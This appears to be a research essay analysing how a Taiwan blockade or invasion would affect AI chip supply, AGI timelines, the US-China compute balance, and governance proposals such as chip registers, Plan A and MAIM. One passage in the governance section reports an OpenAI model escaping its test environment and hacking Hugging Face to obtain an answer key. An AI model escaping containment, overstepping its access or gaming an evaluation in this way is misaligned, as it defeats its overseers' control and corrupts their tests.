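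Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced chips vary because they measure different things. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) says TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, but that is the whole company's share, and TSMC also has factories abroad. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts the island's own share of cutting-edge logic chips at 62 per cent, based on 2024 production capacity. The higher figure is the better guide for AI chips, since Taipei Times reports that TSMC makes nearly all of the leading ones. *Taiwan Dominates Global AI Server Supply* (T0@st, 2025) reports that Taiwan's government estimated the island's share of AI servers at 90 per cent, but that probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies assemble elsewhere.

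Packaging may be a bigger problem than fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the remaining dies went into phones, computers and other products. In an emergency, governments could move some of that production to AI, but they could not do the same with packaging because AI already uses almost all of it.

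### Factories outside Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024. The company broke ground on a fifth plant there on 4 December 2026 and plans to invest $265 billion in the site, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The second plant's building was finished in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC would start moving in the equipment only in the last quarter of 2026. That plant should start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027, and the third should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade.

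TSMC still can't finish an AI chip in Arizona. It made some of Nvidia's first American GB300 processors there in July 2026, but they had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant this year, and t.media reports plans to complete two by 2028. If a war started in 2027, processors made in Arizona might have nowhere nearby to be packaged. Intel, which does its own advanced packaging, might take some of the work, but Nvidia would probably have to adapt its designs first.

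Most of TSMC's production will remain in Taiwan for years. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* cites estimates that the company's American investments might shift only 15 per cent of production by 2030. The research firm TrendForce projected that the United States would have about 22 per cent of advanced logic production by then, up from 11 per cent in 2021, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Leans Into Artificial Intelligence Chips* (2025). That projection predates the latest $100 billion of TSMC's Arizona plan, but a plant started now will add little by 2030. TSMC is also still expanding in Taiwan, which has 13 of the 25 plants it is building this year, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

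Samsung and Intel are the obvious substitutes. Samsung has made Nvidia chips before, including most of the gaming processors that Nvidia launched in 2020, and TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* notes that Samsung has won contracts from Tesla. But a chip designed for TSMC's process can't be made on Samsung's without changes. Nvidia's engineers would have to adapt the design, order new masks (the plates that carry the chip's pattern) and help Samsung raise the share of chips that work. Nvidia would also compete for capacity with every other company that had lost access to TSMC.

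The chip industry has little spare capacity. *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC had already told Nvidia and Broadcom it couldn't give them as much capacity as they wanted. *The GPU Tsunami* (Bajarin, 2026), by an industry analyst, also finds that demand for leading-edge wafers exceeds what TSMC can supply. The shortage is pushing customers towards Samsung and Intel, which would help if a war came later, but it also means that no large factory is idle and able to take over TSMC's work.

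China's chipmakers depend less on Taiwan, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that Chinese AI chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's and hard to make in large numbers. They attribute this to US restrictions on exports of the advanced lithography machines that print the smallest features. Huawei accounts for only a small share of the world's AI computing power.

### Quarantine, blockade and destruction

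A quarantine might hardly affect exports of AI chips at first, because the chips are light and valuable enough to ship by air. The larger risk is to Taiwan's imports, because its chip plants need a steady supply of chemicals and electricity, and the electricity comes mostly from imported fuel. A two-week quarantine that let most cargo through would probably do AI developers very little harm.

A blockade that closed the airports would stop chip exports at once. Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026) argues that even a partial blockade would stop them and could last for months, but whether it stopped exports would depend on whether it covered air freight. Bloomberg Economics expects that chip inventories would run out within weeks and that exports could take months to restart if the plants had stood idle.

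The shortage would therefore last longer than the blockade. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If a three-month blockade stopped production and ruined the wafers in progress, the first new chips would ship about four months after the plants restarted. If the restart itself took a few weeks, AI developers would go about eight months without new chips from Taiwan.

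The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 is a poor guide to how AI developers would cope with a war over Taiwan. In Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), a researcher judged in April that a long crisis there probably wouldn't derail the growth of compute, though it could slow the building of data centres and reduce Gulf investment in AI. AI companies can get the energy and money that the Gulf supplies elsewhere, at a price, but nobody else can supply most of the chips that come from Taiwan. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) adds that companies can't easily stockpile chips or switch to different ones, which may require new software and certification.

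An invasion could destroy Taiwan's chip factories outright. Bloomberg Economics notes that many military targets in Taiwan are close to important economic sites, so even precise strikes could damage the factories. Cyberattacks or severed cables could also cut off their utilities, and engineers may refuse to work during a siege. Taiwan might also disable the factories itself. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason say they think sabotaging key equipment is a more credible plan than blowing up the buildings.

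Bloomberg Economics published these estimates of economic loss in February 2026:

| First-year loss of GDP | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% |

The figures rest on strong assumptions. Both the blockade and the war are assumed to last a year, although Bloomberg Economics thinks a blockade would probably end much sooner and a war of a few months is plausible. The 40 per cent loss for Taiwan is an assumption based on other modern wars. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China falls to zero, but neither country attacks the other's homeland and nobody uses nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out export bans on critical minerals, and it may understate a stock market crash, given how much American share prices now depend on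 AI. Chatham House quotes a Bloomberg forecast of about 5 per cent for a blockade, so its figure isn't a separate estimate.

Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut South Korea's GDP by 23 per cent, largely by disrupting shipping and electronics supply chains. This is also worrying for AI, because processors made in Arizona would still need Korean memory even if they could be packaged there.

### How long recovery would take

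In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Baram Sosis cites two very different estimates. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

The estimates measure different things, which explains some of the gap. A rival could match TSMC's technology in 20 months and still make only a fraction as many chips. The 15-year estimate is about the volume of all microprocessors, and assumes the world would have to replace Taiwan's factories, tools and engineering knowledge together.

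The 15-year estimate dates from 2022, when TSMC made no advanced chips in the United States, and new factories have since made it out of date. It also looks too pessimistic next to Bloomberg Economics' figures. In the war scenario, which allows for lost Taiwanese materials and packaging, output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent, but the remaining quarter would still use far better chips than anything available in the early 2000s.

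AI chip production probably could not return to its pre-war volume within twenty months. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and needed more than four years to reach volume production there. The second plant will take about two years to go from a finished building to volume production, with help from experienced engineers in Taiwan. After an invasion, some of those engineers would be dead, trapped or unwilling to work for either side. Every chipmaker would also be ordering lithography machines from the same Dutch supplier, ASML.

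A substantial recovery within 20 months is more plausible if the war starts later. By the end of 2028, Arizona should have two working chip plants and perhaps its first packaging plants. AI also needs only a modest share of the world's advanced logic chips, so governments could restore the supply for AI well before the supply for phones and cars recovered. If an invasion destroyed Taiwan's plants in the next two years, two to four years seems a reasonable guess for how long the supply of AI chips would take to recover. Recovery could take considerably longer if the Arizona plants couldn't run without parts and expertise from Taiwan.

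### A simple estimate of the delay

Suppose that progress towards AGI depends on hardware and software together. Let h be the logarithmic growth rate of hardware and a that of software. A logarithmic rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so fourfold growth gives ln 4 = 1.39. If hardware growth stops for D months, the world loses h × D of progress. Once hardware starts growing again, progress makes up that loss at a rate of h + a, so:

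delay = D × h / (h + a)

With fourfold hardware growth, threefold software growth and a 20-month stop, the delay is 20 × 1.39 / (1.39 + 1.10), or about 11 months.

A more current hardware rate is 3.3x a year, the average growth in AI computing power since 2022 according to an annual report on AI cited by Taipei Times in April 2026. The total had reached the equivalent of about 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 3.3x a year, the delay is about 10 months.

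The estimate that software improves threefold a year is less certain, and may now be too low. If the whole industry were progressing at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, and hardware were growing no faster than before, software would have to be improving about thirtyfold a year. A 20-month hardware stop would then delay AGI by about five months, because hardware would account for much less of the progress.

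But software progress also needs compute for experiments. If the hardware stop also costs a fraction s of software progress, the formula becomes:

delay = D × (h + s × a) / (h + a)

| Hardware growth per year | Software growth per year | Hardware stop | Delay if software is unaffected | Delay if software progress halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3x | 3x | 8 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 3.3x | 3x | 20 months | 10 months | 15 months |
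| 3.3x | 3x | 36 months | 19 months | 27 months |
| 3.3x | 30x | 20 months | 5 months | 13 months |

The last row shows how much depends on whether software can keep improving without new chips. Automating AI research makes that harder, because automated researchers need chips too. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post that extends the *AI 2027* scenario, points out that once AI does the research, the amount of intellectual work depends on how much compute it gets. A company with a fixed number of chips can then add automated researchers only by making each one use less compute. The five-month estimate is therefore probably too optimistic.

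The formula assumes that hardware growth stops completely, which is fairly close to the truth if Taiwan's plants are gone. When the stock of AI chips grows 3.3x a year, about 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. If the rest of the world produced a quarter of the past year's output, the stock would grow by only about 17 per cent the next year, compared with the usual 230 per cent.

The delay to AI development would be shorter than the stop in chip production, mainly because existing chips would keep working, apart from a few that failed each year. AI companies could move some of these chips from serving customers to research. This would reduce their revenue at a bad time, but a company that thought it was close to AGI might do it anyway.

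If AGI was already close when the war began, it could arrive before the chip supply recovered. With 3.3x hardware growth and threefold software growth, AGI would arrive during a 20-month stop if it was less than about 10 months away when the war began. If it was six months away, it would arrive about six and a half months late, assuming software kept its pace. An invasion in late 2027 might therefore do little to stop AGI if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right. If AGI was further off, the war would impose the full delay.

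### Who would come out ahead

The United States has many more AI chips than China and would still have them during a war. Whether its lead grew or shrank would depend on how many chips each country could still make. Suppose the United States has ten units of compute and China has one. If each adds one unit in the first year of a war, the American lead falls from 10 times China's compute to 5.5 times, although the gap is still nine units. To keep its tenfold lead, the United States would have to add ten times as much compute as China.

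Making AI chips in the United States could be difficult while Arizona lacks chip packaging. TSMC's American plants would produce better chips than Chinese plants, but China's chipmakers already have a working supply chain for their own AI chips. Sosis thinks a war would disrupt Chinese production less than American production unless someone bombed the factories. American companies could also lose more new chips than Chinese companies, because they buy many more from Taiwan.

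China would lose its own supply from Taiwan, however, and Sosis expects that the United States would stop selling it chips and crack down on smuggling. Bloomberg Economics assumes that Chinese industry would be 30 per cent short of chips during a war, even after China stopped exporting the chips it makes.

The forum post on the Taiwan invasion tries to model the balance of computing power between the US and China, using figures from *AI 2027*. The leading American project starts in May 2025 with about nine times as much compute as the leading Chinese one. In one scenario, China invades in November 2026, which cuts the flow of new American chips by a factor of 18, and each country merges its own AI companies. By late 2028, the two projects have done about the same total amount of computing.

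This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that Chinese compute keeps growing fivefold a year after the invasion, as if China lost nothing. With a more realistic loss, China would take longer to catch up or might not catch up at all. In another version, where extra compute brings diminishing returns, the United States keeps its lead unless China steals the best American model. TrendForce reported a similar fear that China might eventually catch up if America had to rely on Intel alone. TSMC's Arizona plants have since made that less likely.

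Even if China captured Taiwan's factories intact, it would probably struggle to run them. Yadav and Reason note that the lithography machines need constant maintenance and might not run properly for even a day without skilled staff, who might not cooperate. China could instead train its models on older chips. Yadav and Reason think this might cost less than 10 to 20 times as much as training on the newest ones, and a government could decide to pay that.

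China might gain more from a settlement. Sosis suggests that it could blockade Taiwan or seize outlying islands to get looser export controls, or even access to technology from TSMC or ASML. If the fighting spread to chip plants in both countries, neither side could add much to its stock of chips, and the United States would benefit from already having more.

The United States would probably keep its lead in compute for the first year or two. After that, China could narrow the gap if its factories were intact and Arizona's recovery was slow. A war at the end of the decade would favour the United States more than an earlier one, as long as American packaging plants opened on time and China did not make an equally large advance in chipmaking.

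### How a war could speed AI up

A wartime government could spend far more on AI, but it couldn't buy chips that weren't being made. Stratechery reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the AI industry's shortage to a lack of chips rather than power. Faster permits for data centres and power stations would help little until chip production recovered.

State direction would be more useful because a government could decide who got the remaining chips. Apple expects to receive more than 100 million chips from TSMC's Arizona plant in 2026, according to GeekRadar. The US government could order the plant to make AI processors instead, but the switch would take months because iPhone processors and AI chips need different masks and packaging.

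The government could also combine the AI companies' existing chips. The forum post assumes that a merger would give the leading American project 2.5 times as much compute, which equals about nine months of normal hardware growth at 3.3x a year. At least for that project, a 20-month stop would then cause a delay of under six months instead of about 10. Rival companies would have to stop much of their own work, and the merger could waste time if their software and staff were hard to combine.

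Secrecy would have mixed effects. Companies inside a national project could share methods they now hide from each other, and China would find it harder to copy American models. But researchers outside the project would no longer learn from its results, and the project would lose their ideas and criticism. Each side would also have more reason to sabotage the other's project, and Sosis thinks enough sabotage could delay AGI significantly.

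Military money might not go towards AGI at all, because armed forces at war want drones, targeting systems and code-breaking tools that work within months. One trader on the Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* argued that a war would probably be too short for military-funded research to make up for the loss of chips. That seems right if AGI is only a few years away.

If AGI is decades away, a war could bring it forward. The chip industry would probably recover within several years, but hostility after the war could keep military spending on AI high for much longer, as the Cold War did for nuclear weapons and space technology. A war in 2029 might therefore delay AI in the early 2030s but still lead to AGI sooner than it would have arrived without a war.

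## What the order of events means for AI governance

Most proposals for governing advanced AI work through chips, because chips are easier to count and control than ideas. Governments can restrict who buys them, keep a register of where they are, or limit how many a company may use to train one model. These measures are easier in peacetime, when Taiwan can supply chips steadily. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* points out that AI could shape a conflict over the island, and that events in the Taiwan Strait could also change how AI develops. If a war came before AGI, governments could be left with rules written for a chip market that no longer existed.

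### What each tool needs from Taiwan

American export controls keep the best AI chips, and the machines for making them, away from China. They give Washington an advantage because China wants a supply that the United States and its allies control. If a war destroyed TSMC's plants in Taiwan, there would be few new chips to withhold, and the United States would stop selling them to China anyway. The controls on machines would matter more, because both countries would be trying to expand production and only the United States could buy ASML's machines. Someone who expects an early war should therefore care more about the controls on machines than the controls on chips.

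A register of chips would let governments notice if someone was gathering enough of them for a dangerous project. The most detailed estimates come from work on Plan A, a US–China deal to slow AI development that the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the plan, the two governments could find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and governments could trace many of the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a forum discussion, includes an estimate that a secret project would have at most about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

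These estimates assume peace. In a war, both countries would have good reason to move chips out of large data centres, which are easy to bomb, and foreign inspectors would go home. If governments lost track of 10 per cent of chips instead of 1.5 per cent, the hidden stock would be nearly seven times as large. A secret project that grew in proportion would have over a fifth of a leading company's pre-deal compute. But a war would also stop most new chips from arriving. A register that governments had finished beforehand would therefore give a fairly accurate total for years, which is a good reason to start one early.

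Some people object to tracking for other reasons. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another Astral Codex Ten post, responds to critics who called the chip rules in Plan A Orwellian. A war would make their worry more serious, because governments can claim such powers more easily in wartime and are often slow to give them up.

An unchanged limit on training compute would allow more capable models over the course of a chip shortage, because software would keep improving. If software improved threefold a year during a 20-month stop in chip production, the same amount of compute would achieve about six times as much by the end. The limit would then allow much more capable models than its designers intended. A government at war would be unlikely to lower it, and it would seem less necessary during the shortage because fewer companies could reach it.

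Another kind of limit applies to how a company divides its compute. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, mentions a possible rule that companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and development. The rule would be least likely to last during a war, when it would be most useful, because a company close to AGI would want to move chips from customers to research, and the government might want the same.

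One commenter on the forum version of the Plan A announcement would rather restrict the total supply of compute, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A war over Taiwan would also restrict the supply, but crudely, for perhaps two to four years, and without any agreement about how to use the time.

A war over Taiwan could indirectly weaken AI companies' own safety rules. These companies promise to test their models, restrict dangerous abilities, and delay a release if the tests go badly. To keep these promises, they need time and the freedom to refuse government demands, and a government at war might allow them neither. Wartime secrecy would also shut out the independent testers who might notice that a company had broken its own rules.

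A wartime project would still have the problems that the rules address. In the interview, 80,000 Hours describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. A military laboratory could have a similar accident without the public hearing about it. The chip shortage might help a little, because companies would train fewer large models and could spend longer testing each one. But they would probably do the extra testing only if the law or a government contract required it.

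A war over Taiwan would threaten an agreement between the United States and China more than any other tool for governing AI. Neither country would let the other's inspectors into its data centres while their navies were fighting. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, over tensions around Ukraine. This ended the treaty's inspections, even though the dispute was not about nuclear arms control. The treaty expired in 2026.

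A crisis that stopped short of war could have the opposite effect. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. A frightening two-week quarantine of Taiwan might persuade Washington and Beijing that they needed better ways to talk, including about AI. Counting on this would be reckless, since a quarantine could also turn into a blockade.

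### Plan A

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in its scenario without the deal, and the deal delays it until 2040. The United States and China would:

1. take joint control of the supply of new AI chips
2. locate nearly all existing chips
3. move the chips to data centres that each country's auditors can inspect
4. raise the permitted level of AI together, and pause at roughly the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s
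5. use that AI to work out how to build superintelligence safely

The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

The deal's first step, controlling the chip supply, depends on Taiwan. *Introducing Plan A* calls this step easy because every important factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The quoted phrase is the blogger's own, and the AI Futures Project has not endorsed it. It describes Taiwan poorly, because the United States and China disagree about who should control the island. Taiwan's government would have to admit auditors from China, which claims the island as its own. Beijing objects to treating Taiwan as a country, so it would probably resist giving Taipei a seat in the talks.

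Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that countries with large parts of the chip supply chain would take part in consultations from the start. This would work for the Netherlands and South Korea, but Taiwan would need a special arrangement. Taiwan has the factories the deal needs most, and it is also the most likely cause of a war that would end the deal.

The dates make this worse. In the scenario, an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue the deal, and US officials think the danger over Taiwan may be growing then. The deal then has to last about a decade. If the annual rate of war were 3 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for ten years would be 74 per cent. It would be 61 per cent at an annual rate of 5 per cent, and 37 per cent at 10 per cent.

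Kokotajlo would probably say those rates are too high for a world with the deal. China would have less reason to fear that American AI was about to leave it powerless, and each year of growth would give both countries more to lose from a breakdown. That should reduce the risk of a war about AI, but it would do less to prevent a war over Taiwanese independence or Xi's legacy.

If the deal breaks down, Plan A requires destroying the compute built since the deal began. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. This is meant to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal, so that they do not resume racing with ten or a hundred times as much.

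The switch could be valuable in a war over Taiwan, because two enemies would otherwise have years of extra chips to use in a rush towards superintelligence. But a government could also use it for reasons unrelated to AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, says the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the discussion below it, the post's author imagines China deciding to destroy everyone's compute because the American economy depends on it more. During a blockade, Beijing could threaten America's new data centres to keep the US Navy away. Washington could threaten China's in return, which might help prevent the blockade.

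A member of the Plan A team replied to the post that even a loosely structured deal would be much better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better structure. Rules for a crisis over Taiwan would be fairly easy to add. The two governments could agree in advance that inspectors would stay in place during a quarantine, or that neither would use the switch until several days of talks had failed. Either government might break these promises in a war, but the rules could still prevent a smaller crisis from ending the deal by accident.

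### Deterrence by sabotage

A US–China deal might never happen, and some strategists would rely on threats instead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy proposed in 2025, resembles nuclear deterrence. If one country made an aggressive bid for sole control of very powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response. Lawfare mentions MAIM among several influential proposals that treat AI competition much like the nuclear arms race.

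The strategy also calls for making AI chips in the United States, so its supporters recognise that relying on Taiwan is dangerous. But the strategy works best when the two countries are otherwise at peace, because a cyberattack on an American data centre would then be an unmistakable warning about AI. During a war over Taiwan, the same attack might be a warning, an attempt to disrupt military computing, or the start of a larger strike. The threat of such an attack would also deter much less, since a country already under attack has less reason to hold back.

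Taiwan creates another problem for MAIM even before a war. TSMC's plants are the most vulnerable part of America's AI supply chain, so a Chinese government that wanted to sabotage American AI could consider a blockade. If Washington moved production home to prevent this, Beijing might have to impose one soon or lose the option. Supporters of MAIM could rightly reply that China has easier ways to interfere with a single project, since a blockade would take months to have much effect and would also hurt China.

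### Factories, reserves and exports

Moving chip production out of Taiwan would reduce the damage from a war. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. In February 2026 Taiwan called moving 40 per cent of its chip capacity to the United States "impossible", but American factories could meet a large share of US demand with a smaller share of Taiwan's capacity. The American target still looks far too ambitious, since most of TSMC's production will stay in Taiwan for years.

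Washington is using tariffs to push companies towards the target. Under a trade deal from January 2026, chipmakers that expand in the United States can import up to 2.5 times their new capacity free of extra tariffs while they build, Taipei Times reported. The US commerce secretary had mentioned a possible 100 per cent general tariff on chips, though this was undecided at the time. Taiwan's chief negotiator, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, described the policy as "not 'move', but 'build'", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan aims to be strategic AI partner in US tariff deal* (2026). The distinction matters to Taipei because it wants the investment without giving other countries less reason to protect the island.

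Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* argues that Taiwan, already indispensable for its chips, should become indispensable to AI infrastructure and governance too. A threat to the island would then be a threat to much of the world's AI, so other countries would have more reason to help defend it. This could make Beijing more cautious about starting a war for political reasons, but it could also make the island a more attractive target for a government that wanted to stop American AI.

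The case for building chip factories outside Taiwan still seems stronger. Taiwan's chips might not deter a leader who cares more about unification than the economy, while spare factories would help regardless of how a war started. The main risk is that Beijing attacks before the new plants make an attack less useful. Washington could reduce that risk by not announcing a year by which it will be independent of Taiwan. It could also prioritise packaging plants, which Arizona still lacks.

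Chip reserves are less promising than they sound. Production grows so quickly that a reserve soon becomes too small. If chip output grew 3.3x a year, a reserve equal to three months of today's output would equal less than one month of output a year later, and its chips would be a year old. A company would normally do better to use the chips in a data centre, and the government could redirect them in a war.

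Stockpiling other things makes more sense. Governments could help factories in Arizona run without Taiwan by storing memory, packaging materials and spare parts for them. Taiwan could also store more fuel, which would let its chip plants operate longer in a quarantine and give Beijing less hope of a quick surrender. Unlike new factories in Arizona, fuel reserves wouldn't make Taiwan less important to other countries.

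Looser controls on chip exports would give China more to lose from a war and perhaps less reason to stop American AI development, but they would also strengthen China's own AI industry. The United States couldn't take the chips back if relations got worse, and China could use them to catch up and then fight anyway.

Whether to loosen chip export controls to reduce the risk of war depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI is two years away, chips exported now would be used in the race to build it, and better trade relations would have little time to prevent a war. If AGI is 20 years away, today's chips will be obsolete long before it arrives, and a small reduction in the risk of war each year could add up to a large one. Since the AI race probably adds little to the risk of an invasion in 2027, loosening the controls now would give up a lot for a small gain in safety.

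Kokotajlo's list of near-term policies includes either enforcing the chip export controls or repealing them. This makes some sense, because controls that smugglers can easily avoid give Beijing a grievance without keeping many chips out of China.

### Trading chips in a Taiwan crisis

Chips could become part of a bargain before a war starts. *Flipping the Script*, by Doomberg, quotes a scenario from Eyck Freymann in *Foreign Affairs* in which China gradually increases its control over Taiwan, but AI chips can still go to the United States, "at least for now". The White House would then have to decide whether to escalate, knowing that a confrontation might stop the shipments. China could use continued shipments as a reward for American restraint.

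China might also demand the better access to chips that Sosis describes, in return for lifting a blockade or as part of a peace settlement after a war. A president who expected AGI soon would probably refuse, but one who didn't might consider this a minor concession, or even welcome a new market for American companies.

A Taiwan crisis could become harder to settle once governments recognize AGI. Until then, Washington can offer Beijing access to chips to avoid a war, but after that both governments would want the chips too much to compromise. AI officials can't do much about that during a blockade, but they could explain to the likely negotiators beforehand how much different kinds of chip access are worth. Otherwise the United States might unintentionally give away several years of its lead in AI.

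### Trading Taiwan in an AI deal

The trade could also go the other way, with Washington offering less support for Taiwan in return for Chinese restraint on AI. Events in 2026 show how this might start. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, Trump was undecided about an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion. Blanchard and Lee (2026) reported in *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales delays* that Washington had not notified Taipei of any delay. In August, American hawks urged Trump to approve the package before the next summit. Observers told The Star that Trump might be miscalculating if he tried to use the package to pressure Beijing (*US hawks push Trump on multibillion-dollar Taiwan arms deal*, 2026).

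Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Before the meeting, The News International's *Trump-Xi meeting could put Taiwan arms sales in focus* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Xi would press Trump to halt arms sales to Taiwan, citing a 1982 joint statement in which Washington said it intended to reduce them gradually. After the meeting, the timing of the arms package was still uncertain. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) quoted analysts who thought Washington might wait because the two leaders planned to meet twice more that year.

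The arms package was still on hold on 29 September, according to Newsday's *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026). Taiwan's defence minister said there had been no notice of a policy change and that talks on individual deals were continuing (Wu, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*, 2026). In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI.

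None of these reports describes a trade of arms for AI guardrails, and Trump has other reasons to want good relations with Beijing. But the same two leaders are discussing both subjects, and Trump has called the arms package a "negotiating chip". They could easily link the two informally, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

Some Americans might find such a trade attractive. An argument for restraint from Brookings (2026) holds that the United States can protect its core interests even if Taiwan loses its autonomy. It cites Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, who said Taiwan was "very important" but not an "existential" interest. Someone who agreed, and also thought superintelligence might kill everyone, could conclude that a good AI deal was worth conceding Taiwan.

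Trading American concessions on Taiwan for an AI deal would harm the people of Taiwan, and it would probably undermine the deal too. Plan A depends on joint control of the chip supply, but if Beijing controlled Taiwan, it might have sole control of the most important factories. If the factories did not survive, the United States would lose much of the supply behind its lead in compute. Kokotajlo says that Plan A preserves this lead in return for sharing American research, so the bargain would look much worse to Washington without that supply. The deal could also make a war more likely if Beijing took the concessions as a sign that the United States would not fight.

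A temporary delay in arms sales is a more plausible concession because Washington can reverse it. China could also reverse most limits on its AI projects, so the two promises would at least be similar in that respect. But a delay that pushed deliveries back to 2031 would leave Taiwan without those weapons in a 2029 war.

The United States and China may struggle to agree on terms even if Taiwan is left out of the negotiations. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the parts of Plan A that most attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Including Taiwan would give the negotiators more to trade, but the talks could also fail over it.

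### Which policies hold up in each order

The table rates the main policies by how much they would help with AI in each order. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Policy | War before recognition | War after recognition, before AGI | AGI before war | Neither for decades | Useful in every order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Little | Little | Yes | Less as China makes its own | No |
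| Register of chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on training compute | Little at first | Only if governments keep them | Yes | Yes, if updated | No |
| US–China agreement to slow down | Only after the war | Only after the war | Yes | Yes, if it lasts | No |
| Safety rules inside companies | Yes | Yes, if they have legal force | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technology for verifying agreements | Yes, for a later deal | Yes, for a later deal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
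| Chip plants outside Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes, at high cost | No |
| More fuel storage in Taiwan | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes, at low cost | Yes |
| Looser chip exports | No | No | Risky | Perhaps | No |

The order matters most for policies that need Chinese cooperation or a continuing supply of chips. Verification technology is useful whichever comes first, because developing it doesn't require an agreement first. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment would take a year or two to get ready. If a war ended in 2030 and both governments wanted limits on AI, that delay could matter a lot.

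*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, takes a similar view of verification. It also recommends more transparency about automated AI research, more government expertise, and work to help society recover from disruption caused by AI. Most of this would be worth doing whether or not a war came first. Its recommendation to extend the American lead over China depends more on which comes first. A war could change that lead by affecting who can still make chips, and a larger lead could give Beijing more reason to fight.

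### A numerical example

Suppose that a government has enough money and staff for one of three policies. A slowdown agreement is worth 10 points if AGI comes first, but loses 2 points if war comes first because the effort was wasted. Chip plants outside Taiwan are worth 2 points if AGI comes first and 9 if war does. Verification technology is worth 6 points either way. If p is the chance that war comes first, the expected values are:

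agreement = 10(1 − p) − 2p = 10 − 12p

chip plants = 2(1 − p) + 9p = 2 + 7p

verification = 6

The four probabilities in the next table come from the earlier invasion estimates. The lower two are based on a median of two years to AGI, and the higher two on a median of 20 years.

| Chance that war comes first | Agreement | Chip plants | Verification | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.0 | 2.6 | 6 | Agreement |
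| 22% | 7.4 | 3.5 | 6 | Agreement |
| 46% | 4.5 | 5.2 | 6 | Verification |
| 74% | 1.1 | 7.2 | 6 | Chip plants |

With these values, the agreement is the best choice if p, the probability that war comes before AGI, is below 33 per cent. The chip plants are best if p is above 57 per cent, and verification is best in between. Someone who expects AGI within about two years should therefore work on the agreement, even if they take the higher estimate of the risk of war. Someone who can't decide whether p is 22 or 74 per cent should use the average, 48 per cent, and choose verification.

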